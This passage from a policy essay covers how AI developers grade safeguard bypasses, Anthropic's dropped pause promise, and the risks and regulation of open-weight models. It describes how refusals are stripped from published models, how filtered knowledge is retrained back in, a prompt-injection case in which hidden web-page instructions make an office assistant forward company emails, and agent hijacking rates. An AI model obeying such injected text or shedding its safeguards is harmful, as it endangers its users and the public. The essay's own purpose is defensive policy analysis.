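### Grading a bypass

Developers can't treat every bypass as an emergency, because people find them constantly. Anthropic thought the Amazon one was minor, and the government had acted on it anyway. The company then began drafting a common grading system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It proposed four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the bypass takes someone beyond what existing tools, including weaker AI models, already let them do.
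- **Breadth:** how many different harmful tasks the same technique works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn the bypass into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone else could find or obtain the technique.

The first two measure what an attacker gains, and the others measure how soon this could become a real-world problem. For the most severe bypasses, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to start adding temporary protections as soon as it confirms the severity.

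As an example, two invented bypasses are scored here from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The first is a paragraph on a public forum that anyone can paste into a chat. It gets the model to point out a common type of bug in old website code, which free models will do anyway. The second is the water-plant sequence, which produces attacks that no other available tool can write. The attacks work on equipment from several manufacturers, but only in water plants. The sequence takes a dozen careful prompts and usually a few attempts, and only the researcher who reported it knows about it.

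| Criterion | Forum paragraph | Water-plant sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 1 | 3 |
| Breadth | 1 | 2 |
| Ease of weaponisation | 3 | 2 |
| Discoverability | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |

The totals are equal, but the developer should fix the water-plant sequence first. If somebody posts it online, its discoverability immediately rises to 3 and its total to 10. The forum paragraph is already as public and easy to use as possible, and it still does little harm. Adding the scores therefore won't work, and Anthropic's June proposal gave no other rule for combining them. A sensible rule would be to judge a bypass's urgency by its capability gain and use discoverability mainly to estimate how much time is left.

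Capability gain is also the easiest criterion for a developer to understate, because it depends on what competitors' models can do. Anthropic judged the Amazon bypass partly this way, after its tests showed that weaker models could identify the same software flaws. That judgment may well have been correct, but grading a bypass against other companies' models, like the test of marginal risk, can overlook how small increases add up.

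### The promise to pause

A developer also has to decide what to do when it can't make a model safe enough. Anthropic's 2023 policy set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. If the company couldn't put the safeguards in place in time, it would pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training". Later versions described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place.

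Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026. Its main reason was that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. It argued in its 2026 policy that if one developer paused while the others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet.

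Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. Telling whether a model had crossed a threshold had been surprisingly hard. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and by the time they finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic added that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards needed for later models. Williams and Freund report another reason, that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a pause.

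Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and a narrower promise. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors with an extremely capable model, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. The promise no longer applies if Anthropic no longer thinks it has a significant lead. A revision in April 2026 clarified that the company may still pause whenever it sees fit, but doesn't require it to.

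The old promise was always weaker than many people thought, because a footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors didn't have similar ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts in his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the post recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that it had. Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to prefer an honest statement of the company's plans over a promise it probably wouldn't keep.

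Anthropic may be right that no company can sustain burdensome precautions while its competitors skip them, but it dropped this promise before ever having to keep it, which weakens the case for relying on voluntary promises. If its reasoning is correct, the same problem applies to every developer, including those that care less about safety.

### Whether developers should keep this duty

The case for leaving corrections to developers is mostly practical. They have the weights and the staff who trained the model, so they are best placed to find the cause of a fault and repair it. They can also act quickly. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions on the day it recognised the problem, and a regulator would probably have taken longer to diagnose the fault and draft an order. Developers usually have the logs too, though this depends on what they store and what their contracts allow.

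These are good reasons for developers to carry out corrections, but weaker reasons for letting them alone decide when a correction is necessary, because the company making that decision also bears the losses. A shutdown loses revenue, angers customers and may send them to a competitor, possibly one with worse safeguards. The GPT-4o case is weak evidence of how a company behaves under that pressure, because the flattery was embarrassing and OpenAI had a commercial reason to remove it. A developer has much less commercial reason to stop attacks on a water plant.

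Anthropic's behaviour in November 2026 is some evidence on the other side. It paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to work on security and safeguards, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Chief executive Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had joined the stock market only 11 days before the announcement, and that Amodei called the launch delays costly. Yet the shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

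So investors don't always punish caution, though one rise in a share price is weak evidence, and holding back a new model is easier than withdrawing one that customers already depend on. The pause also doesn't bring back the old promise, because Anthropic controls when it starts and ends.

Outsiders would also struggle to notice if a developer made the wrong choice, because the logs that make the developer best placed to investigate are private. The public learned that OpenAI's testers had doubts about GPT-4o only because OpenAI later disclosed it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the safety policy normally make the final decision on whether a model's risks are acceptable and tell the board afterwards. The board must approve the decision if it rests largely on the argument that competitors' models are already dangerous. The policy requires an outside review of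 a risk report only if the report covers an extremely capable model and the public version omits important information.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes closing some of this gap with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some, and Amodei wants legislation to require them. They could read the logs and see testers' warnings before a release. But access doesn't give them the power to order a correction, and an evaluator who thinks a model should be withdrawn may still have to persuade people who would lose money by withdrawing it.

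## Developers that publish the model's weights

A developer that publishes its model's weights can't make most of the corrections that OpenAI and Anthropic made to their closed models. Many researchers conclude that its main duties have to come before publication. The argument runs as follows:

1. After publication, nobody can correct or retrieve every copy.
2. The developer is the last party able to act on all the copies, because until publication it holds the only one.
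3. So before publishing, the developer must judge the model by what other people could turn it into, and not by how it behaves as released.

### Whether the developer really is the last to act

Hardly anyone disputes that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them. The industry letter in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) supports more open-weight models but accepts this loss of control and acknowledges that modified versions are hard to trace. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the US government to fund such models but concedes that they have no "kill switch". Some researchers hope to encrypt weights so that a model runs only with an authorised key, but Tse and colleagues note that nobody has shown this working on a leading model.

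Even the honest users who would install a correction may be too numerous for a developer to reach. The Chinese model family Qwen has 151,448 derivative models on Hugging Face, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. A flaw in an original Qwen model could be in thousands of these derivatives, and Qwen's developer can't make their owners fix it.

The second premise is true of the developer's own model, but the danger may not depend on that model alone. If an equally capable model is already available, an attacker can use it instead, so withholding the new one protects nobody. Other people can also reduce the danger without changing any copy of the model, as the water plants would by repairing their control software. But only the developer can decide what goes into the original training data and whether to publish the trained model.

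### How quickly safeguards come off

The third step depends on how easily people can change a published model. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a Financial Times report republished by The Irish Times, says that in May 2026 a Financial Times team removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, using free software and no specialist hardware. The team and the AI safety group Alice also tested models that other people had altered, and these responded to requests about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation.

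The software's creator says that people have used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which have been downloaded 13 million times in total. The download count doesn't show how many people used the models or what for. He also says he removed the safety controls from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google replied that the problem affects all open models and that it tests its own rigorously before launch.

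The Financial Times test shows how fast a model's refusals can disappear. It doesn't show that the answers were correct or would have helped anyone cause harm, which depends on the model's knowledge.

Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite experiments in which training on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's refusals. The software company that trained a model on doctors' notes for a hospital could have done this without noticing.

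### Testing the model as others could alter it

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers estimated what an attacker could gain from the weights. They trained the model for biological and cyber misuse and compared it with other open-weight and closed models.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3, a leading closed model from OpenAI, on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. Models that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had already published did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. According to Zhang, OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss could add new biological capabilities. It published the model anyway, presumably because it thought the addition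 was small enough to accept.

This was a much better test than asking the finished model dangerous questions and counting its refusals. But OpenAI tested its own product and made the final decision itself.

A developer also has to decide which attackers to imitate in its tests. A professional team with rented computers and a year to work can do much more to a model than a lone user with a laptop. Zhang wants developers to specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time before testing starts. Otherwise, it is hard to tell what a failed attempt at misuse shows about the model's safety. Developers of leading models should probably plan for at least a professional team, since one such team could alter the model and publish the result for everybody else.

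Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If tests miss a danger, the developer of a closed model can add a filter later. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend a wider margin for open-weight models, so a test score that is acceptable for a closed model may be too high for an open-weight one.

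The argument's third step goes too far in one respect, because the model's behaviour as released still matters to honest users. Suppose an office assistant built on a published model reads a web page containing hidden instructions to forward the company's emails. The company hasn't removed any safeguards and needs them to work. In a 2025 US government evaluation that the Manhattan Institute cites, attackers were on average 12 times more likely to hijack agents built on DeepSeek's models than agents built on two leading American closed models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so publishing weights doesn't have to mean publishing a badly protected model. A developer therefore needs to test both the released version, to protect its users, and an altered version, to protect everyone else.

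### Protections that might survive

Removing a model's refusals exposes any dangerous information the model contains, so the most promising protection is to keep such material out of the training data. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) describes this filtering as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release.

Making a trained model forget what it has learned holds up much worse than filtering its training data. Tse and colleagues cite research in which training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples broke the best of these forgetting methods. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work on ordinary language models in which undoing the filtering took up to 10,000 steps of further training, on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

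The same study tested filtering on models that work with proteins instead of text. The researchers left viral proteins out of the training data and found that the models became worse at tasks involving viral proteins but no worse with other proteins. They then acted as attackers and trained the models on the missing material. One such run took close to ten hours on a high-end AI chip. At $5 an hour, that is about $50, a very low price for attacking the most durable safeguard we have. But these models had at most 3 billion weights, and attacking a leading language model would cost more. The attacker would also need the missing material, which may be harder to find for weapons research than for viral proteins.

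Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make it harder to train suppressed knowledge back into a model. They chose medical knowledge as the kind to suppress, and alternated ordinary training with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. Bringing the medical knowledge of a model with a billion weights up to the level of an unfiltered model then took over 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone.

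That is a big improvement for such a simple method. Even if it also multiplied the $50 by 20, the attack would cost only $1,000. That figure is hypothetical because the two experiments used different kinds of model, but it shows that a safeguard can become 20 times stronger and still be cheap to attack.

Filtering also doesn't suit every danger. From the research so far, Casper and colleagues conclude that it works for removing an entire field of science or engineering, but not for narrow scientific topics or simple tendencies such as toxic language. OpenAI's researchers found one version of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. Developers often don't publish how much data they removed, which makes it hard to tell why such attempts fail. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that it is given in a prompt or allowed to look up. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the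 Financial Times that a model without this knowledge might not recognise a malicious request.

Cyberattacks are an especially hard case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A model that knew nothing about attacks on industrial control software would be useless to the attacker in the water-plant example, and of little use to the plants' engineers.

Developers might get around this by training a model so that the dangerous knowledge sits in a separate part, which they can leave out of the published version. Anthropic has worked on this with the company AE Studio. Tse and colleagues say that researchers have so far demonstrated this approach only at small scale.

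### The gap between open-weight and closed models

Weak safeguards matter less if a model can't do much harm. For years open-weight models were well behind the best closed ones, but the gap has narrowed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months after testing two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the gap at six to ten months through most of 2025.

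A few months can still mean a large difference in ability if closed models are improving fast. Also in July, AISI and its American counterpart CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, shortly before the planned publication of its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest leading models. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 couldn't complete the hardest levels of a test based on flaws in the Chrome browser, on which the leading American models averaged 76.2%. But it did better than GLM-5.2 and set a new record for open-weight models. Its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

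Bengio and colleagues also estimate that the gap varies from 3 to 12 months depending on the capability, so a developer can't use the cyber estimate to judge a model's knowledge of biology.

While the gap lasts, defenders can use it to fix flaws in their systems. Suppose a closed model released in January is the first that can find a certain kind of flaw in water-plant software, and its developer gives the plants early access. If the July estimate holds, anyone will be able to download a model with the same ability sometime between May and August. A plant that needs a year to replace its equipment would still be vulnerable then.

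### Measuring the added danger

Measuring a model's marginal risk is the usual way to account for what attackers already have. The test is sensible, but its result depends heavily on which versions a developer compares.

Suppose testers give two models 100 tasks that each require writing a working attack on industrial control software. The table shows how many tasks each model completes. The figures are invented.

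| Version tested | New model | Best model already published |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 3 | 10 |
| Refusals removed | 35 | 38 |
| Refusals removed, then trained on attack code | 52 | 44 |

As released, the new model looks safer than the one already available, and it still looks slightly safer with its refusals removed. But a team that trained it further could complete eight more attacks with it than with the older model. A developer that tested only the released version would have concluded that publishing the model added no danger.

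Comparing an open model with a closed one can understate the risk of releasing the open model. Suppose the best closed model could complete 70 of the tasks without its filters, but an ordinary customer can get it to complete only 4 with the filters in place. A developer whose own model completes 52 could cite the 70 and say that its model adds nothing new. But attackers can't easily get the closed model to complete 70, so the fair comparison is with the 4, or with the 44 completed by the model they can already download.

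The table also shows how small increases add up. Under a rule that allows any release adding no more than ten attacks, this model would pass, and so would the next four releases if each added another eight. By then the best published model could complete 84 of the tasks. Comparing each release with a fixed starting point as well would show that the total had risen by 40. Tse and colleagues want developers to review the cumulative trend regularly, but they say most evaluations don't yet compare models systematically with what is already available.

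### The case for publishing

Developers have good reason to publish a model's weights when the marginal risk is low, because open weights allow independent research, such as the safety studies of DeepSeek's R1. Open weights also let people adapt a model to languages that large companies neglect, or run it where patient records have to stay on site.

Published weights also help defenders. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers to finish investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents. A defender in that position can't wait for the developer of a closed model to adjust its filters.

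The industry letter of 24 July 2026 included these arguments. It appeared while US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. It had 77 signatories when Anthropic responded three days later, according to PPC Land, and more than 270 by 3 August. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed over the first weekend, although both sell mostly closed models, and that Anthropic didn't sign.

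The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability. They also say that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure. They acknowledge "real and distinct risks" but oppose prohibition, and want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

That last demand is the weakest part of the letter. Waiting for harm makes some sense when the manufacturer can fix the product afterwards, but a developer that has published a model's weights cannot correct all the copies.

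In a reply that Anthropic published on 27 July, Dario Amodei says the company has never advocated a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thinks stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants safety tests to be mandatory before the release of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He acknowledges that the requirement would have to be global to work, and so would need China's agreement.

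Amodei also doubts that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. Zhang has a similar worry about cyberattacks, because an attacker needs to find only one weakness while a defender has to protect against all of them.

The defenders' argument seems stronger for software than for biology. Engineers can use a model to find a flaw and then repair it, sometimes within days, but nobody can repair millions of people's immune systems that way. Filtering also seems to work better for biology than for hacking. So there is a reasonable case for removing dangerous biological knowledge from a model before publishing it, even if the developer leaves in much of the security knowledge that defenders need. The cyber risk would then depend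 more on how the model compares with existing ones and how fast defenders can repair flaws.

Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia, which signed the letter, sells chips that run open-weight models, while Anthropic sells a closed alternative. The two sides disagree less than the publicity suggested. The signatories also favour rigorous evaluation, and the main dispute is whether a developer should have to pass a test before publishing a model's weights.

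### Paying or trading for safer releases

If American companies stopped publishing weights, Chinese companies could continue. Chinese open-weight models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. Hedlin argues that abandoning this market would leave the world with more dangerous models. He wants the US government to commit tens of billions of dollars, paid only on delivery, to developers whose open-weight models meet set standards for performance and safety. Developers would then have a financial reason to build in safeguards that nobody will pay extra for now.

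Leading developers want an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against security threats and the copying of their models. The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, proposes granting the exemption if the developers agree to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

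The independent evaluation is the best part of this proposal, because it takes the decision away from a company testing its own product. The schedule is riskier, because a missed release would disappoint businesses that had planned around it, which would put pressure on the evaluators to approve the model. The proposal also calls for models strong enough to beat their Chinese rivals, which could easily make them more dangerous than anything already published. The Manhattan Institute accepts that the range of suitable models may be narrow. A suitable model would have to be better than its rivals at useful work without being better at causing harm.

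Publishing a model that a company first sold as closed also poses a practical difficulty. The company may not have filtered the training data because it expected to rely on filters on its servers, and removing dangerous material from the data later would mean retraining the model. A developer that might publish a model therefore has to prepare before training begins.

### Deciding whether to publish

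Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A green model is safe enough to publish even if somebody deliberately retrains it for harm. A yellow model needs a more limited release, such as access for approved researchers or an API while testing continues. A red model stays unpublished until the developer has reduced the danger and tested it again. If a model turns out to be red after publication, the developer can no longer restrict its release, so a developer who is unsure whether a model is green should treat it as yellow.

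Testing should depend on how capable the model is. Making a university run months of attacks on a small translation model would be wasteful. Tse and colleagues would apply the heaviest testing, including outside audits, to open-weight models that are more capable than the best closed ones, and simpler checks to open-weight models well below that level.

Developers don't yet follow a common standard. Meta's policy is to withhold models that pose a catastrophic risk unless it finds adequate protections. But *Beyond the Binary* criticises Meta for publishing its most advanced models in 2025 without a public assessment under its own safety framework. It also points out that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models is a step towards a common standard. It encourages developers of open-weight models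 to concentrate on safeguards before release and on explaining the risks to later users, because these models are difficult to monitor after release.

### What the developer can still do afterwards

A developer that has published a model should still issue warnings, release corrected versions and remove official copies of faulty versions, because it knows the model well and many users will listen to it. Altered copies on model libraries are harder to deal with, since other people uploaded them.

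If the water-plant developer published a warning on 1 May that included the dangerous sequence of prompts, it would give instructions to everyone who already had the model. It should first warn the plants and the makers of their equipment, with enough detail for them to protect themselves, and then tell the public only what other users need to know.

The developer also has to test the corrected version with the kinds of changes others could make to it, or it may publish the same danger again. It should keep the new version similar enough to the old one that honest users can switch without rebuilding their products. When it removes the official copies of the old version, it should leave a notice explaining why, so that anyone who finds a copy elsewhere knows to avoid it.

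The developer can also look for indirect evidence of problems. If it sells access to the same model through its own API, misuse there may show what people are doing with private copies. It can also examine altered versions that people have posted publicly. Tse and colleagues also describe hidden marks in a model's weights that could help trace a copy to its source, though a determined person can defeat them.

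None of this works unless people can reach the developer. The researcher who found the water-plant fault needed an address to write to on 1 May and somebody to read the email. A developer should provide both for as long as people are likely to use the model, which may be long after it publishes the last version.

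## Those who modify, distribute or host a published model

A developer's warnings and corrected versions help only if the people who have copies of the model act on them. Many users never deal with the developer. They download a version that a stranger has altered, or pay a hosting company to run one for them. Everyone between the developer and the user can add or remove safeguards, so lawmakers and courts have to decide how much of the developer's responsibility these intermediaries take on.

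### When a modifier takes over the developer's duties

The European Union's AI Act gives the main duties to the "provider", which is usually the developer. It has separate rules for passing those duties on when somebody changes an AI system and when somebody changes the model inside it.

Under Article 25 of the Act, a company becomes the provider of another company's high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. It also becomes the provider if it gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. For example, a firm that buys a general office assistant and resells it as a tool for ranking job applicants must meet the Act's requirements for testing, documentation and monitoring. The company that made the assistant is no longer the provider of that product, but it must still give the firm the information it needs,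 unless it had clearly said that nobody should turn the assistant into a high-risk system. These duties start in December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for safety components in regulated products, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

Article 25 works well for the ranking tool because the danger comes from the tool's new purpose. It is much less useful against someone who retrains a model to write attack code and posts the result online, since that person isn't selling a high-risk system.

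The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider, which the Act doesn't specify. This happens only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, its potential for large-scale harm). As an indicative threshold, the Commission counts a modifier as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, the number of calculations used to train it.

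The new provider is mostly responsible for what it changed. It must document the modification, have a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of that data. If the original model posed systemic risk, which the law presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the new provider must also notify the Commission, test the modified model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

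The Commission's page showed no revision of the guidelines as of May 2026. Mondaq dates guidelines on the same subject to 18 July 2026, probably a mistake for 18 July 2025, when the Commission published its own.

### The one-third rule in numbers

Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text. A hypothetical model with 100 billion weights, trained with 10²⁵ operations, would therefore have processed about 17 trillion tokens. A third of that compute is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to process about 5.6 trillion tokens.

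The table compares that line with some smaller changes. The costs assume a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $5 an hour.

| Change to the model | Tokens | Operations | Share of the one-third line | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the line | 5.6 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 100% | $11.6 million |
| Adapting it to doctors' notes | 1 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ | 0.018% | $2,100 |
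| Restoring knowledge that the developer filtered out | 305 million | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 0.0055% | $640 |
| Training away its refusals | 1 million | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 0.000018% | $2 |

The figure of 305 million tokens comes from the experiments on undoing data filtering described earlier, which used smaller models, so that row is only a rough guide. The other amounts of text are invented, but even if they are wrong by a factor of 100, all of these changes stay far below the threshold. Some tools remove refusals by editing the weights directly and need hardly any training.

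Successive modifications can also add up to more than a third of the original compute without any one person reaching that threshold. If four people in turn each use a tenth, the total is 40%.

When a modifier can't find out or estimate the compute used to train the original model, the European Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations if that model posed systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it didn't. For a model that took 10²⁶ operations, this lowers the threshold from 3.3 × 10²⁵ to 3.3 × 10²⁴. A developer that keeps its compute secret could therefore make a modifier take on duties that it would otherwise have avoided.

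### Whether removing safeguards should count

It is debatable whether someone who strips a model's safeguards escapes these duties entirely. The guidelines treat the compute figure as indicative, and the law firm CMS, in *General-purpose AI models*, reads significant change as the core test. Removing the safeguards from a very capable model could significantly change its systemic risk with almost no compute. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains the rule more narrowly, saying that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the compute. Neither the guidelines nor the FAQ is legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. In practice the modifier probably escapes the duties, because the Commission bases its enforcement on its own reading.

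The Commission moves duties to a modifier who crosses the threshold partly because the original developer couldn't reasonably foresee how such a large change would affect the model's risks. But a developer can easily foresee that somebody will spend $2 removing the model's refusals. By the same reasoning, the developer remains responsible for that risk and should include it in its own risk assessment before publishing.

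That still leaves the modifier with no duty to test the altered model or warn anyone about it. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer prefer a reading of the Act that bases duties on how much a change alters the model's risks, which would cover this case. But a small company can estimate the compute it used far more easily than the effect of its changes on systemic risk. The Commission expects few modifiers to meet the compute test at present, and says its approach may change as the technology does.

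A duty could instead apply to anyone who deliberately removes the safeguards of a systemic-risk model and publishes the result. It would not apply to researchers and security staff who need an unrestricted model on their own machines. Part of this idea is already law for one kind of harm. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned placing AI systems on its market without reasonable measures to stop them from making child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images of identifiable people. The ban applies regardless of how much computing power was used.

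The American AI Security Act, a US bill, would have developers submit powerful models to the National Security Agency before release, and again before deploying them after "substantial modifications", MeriTalk reports. To cover open-weight models, such a law would have to specify whether an outsider who modifies one counts as a developer.

Even a better test would mainly bind people regulators can identify. The AI Act's definition of supplying a model covers free models, but only when they are supplied in the course of a commercial activity, so an anonymous hobbyist may fall outside it. Regulators are more likely to find the site that hosts the hobbyist's files.

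### Model libraries

Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that uploads its model to another organization's hosting site remains the provider, and the site doesn't take on the developer's duties. This seems right, because a site with hundreds of thousands of models couldn't test them all, and requiring it to try would probably mean that only large companies could publish models.

A site that hosts models can delete files, suspend uploaders and put warnings on a model's page. Hugging Face lets uploaders require people to request access and accept terms before downloading a model. Its content policy forbids, among other things, sexual material made without the consent of the people it shows. Such a rule is easier to apply to a picture than to a model, because many models can produce forbidden material but few exist only for that purpose.

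In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the image-model site Civitai banned models made to reproduce the likenesses of real people. The news site 404 Media reported that July that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face, so the ban removed them from Civitai without taking them out of circulation. It may still have deterred people who would have used a model if they had come across it, but nobody seems to have measured how many.

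To prevent this, libraries would have to recognise each other's deleted models. They could share hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents, and refuse any upload whose code matches. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so this would catch only exact copies.

Comparing two models' weights is a better way to tell whether one descends from the other. Light fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so someone with both files can often see the resemblance. Heavy retraining makes it harder to find. If someone instead trains a different model to imitate the first one's answers, the two sets of weights may not resemble each other at all.

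Most records of which model another was built from are simpler than this. On Hugging Face, uploaders can name the model they started from, and the site links the two. If the water-plant developer found a fault, it could use those links to contact the people who had built on its model, and ask the site to put a warning on each of their pages. This would take little work and could reach thousands of honest modifiers who had never heard from the developer. But somebody who had built an attack tool would leave out the original model's name, so the links would not lead to them.

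Tracing can show that a file was derived from a certain model, but not who altered it or who is running a copy. Tse and colleagues point out that once the weights are public, a developer can't trace a particular case of misuse back to its source.

### Hosting companies

A hosting company has much more control than a library. It can filter requests, check who its customers are and ban them. It can also add labels or hidden marks to AI-made images and text. Tse and colleagues say nobody can ensure this for copies that people run themselves. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), from the policy site Truth on the Market, says policymakers should recognise that the firms providing access to models are often the best positioned to apply safety controls.

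A lot of use already passes through intermediaries. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, Chinese models in mid-2026 handled about 61% of the text on OpenRouter, a service that routes customers' requests to different models. Most of the leading Chinese models were open-weight. The OpenRouter figure covers one platform and doesn't show how much people run models at home, but rules for hosts would clearly affect many users.

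Competition makes it hard for a host to add safeguards if others don't. Any company with servers can offer a published model, from Amazon and Microsoft to smaller specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks. The Manhattan Institute notes that this pushes prices towards the cost of computing. That is good for customers but leaves little money for safeguards. Suppose a host charges $1 for a quantity of text that costs it 95 cents to produce. A filter that added 8% to its costs would raise them to just under $1.03, so the host would lose money on every sale. If it raised its price, customers could get the same model from a host without the filter.

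A minimum standard for every host in a country would remove much of that pressure. It should at least require a host to keep enough records to investigate abuse, act on credible warnings and tell other hosts when it bans somebody for a serious attack. A careful host also shouldn't let just anyone with a credit card use a model stripped of its safeguards, though security teams may have good reasons to use one.

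An attacker can go to a host abroad, or rent servers and run the model without a host's filters. But that takes skill and money, and it may leave payment records. Rules for hosts are therefore most useful against people who want the easiest service. They also let honest hosts compete without giving up their safeguards.

### What a licence can enforce

A developer can also try to control later users through its licence. Meta's licences, for example, forbid certain uses, including military ones. Some developers don't try to, such as Z.AI, which released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence. That licence lets people do almost anything with the model as long as they keep the copyright notice and licence text.

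A licence works best against an identifiable company with something to lose. If a hosting company openly offers a model for a forbidden purpose, the developer can find out, threaten to sue and ask a model library to remove the company's modified version. Large customers also have lawyers who check licences before engineers install anything, so a prohibition can prevent some misuse without a court case.

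None of this helps much against a criminal using a private copy, since someone planning to sabotage a water plant won't be deterred by the risk of being sued for breach of contract. The legal basis is also uncertain. Copyright may not protect a model's weights, because a computer calculated them. If it doesn't, the developer may have to rely on a contract, which someone who got a copy from a stranger may never have agreed to.

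Under European law, a licence can also shift legal duties to somebody else. Suppose a developer in South Korea clearly forbids use of its model in the EU, and a German company builds the model into software that it sells there anyway. Under the Commission's guidelines, the German company becomes the model's provider. The rule works because the regulator can find the company that sells the software. But it also lets developers avoid European duties for a model they know people will use in Europe, so the Commission is right to insist that the exclusion be clear and unequivocal.

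### Export controls after publication

The United States has usually left published weights out of its export controls. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) describes a January 2025 rule that covered the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations but exempted those already published. The government has since rescinded the rule.

Khawam argues that controls can still work after a model is published if they apply at chokepoints that users can't easily avoid. This is more promising than trying to control the files, because running a very large model requires powerful chips, and far fewer companies own thousands of those chips than there are places to copy a file.

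A US rule of 15 November 2026 shows how a government might use that chokepoint. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule restricts foreign companies' use of advanced American chips in other people's data centres. It puts duties on the chips' suppliers and on data centre operators, including operators outside the United States. The rule had not taken effect as of 18 November, and it may face a legal challenge because the government had advised that its export rules didn't cover providing computing power as a service.

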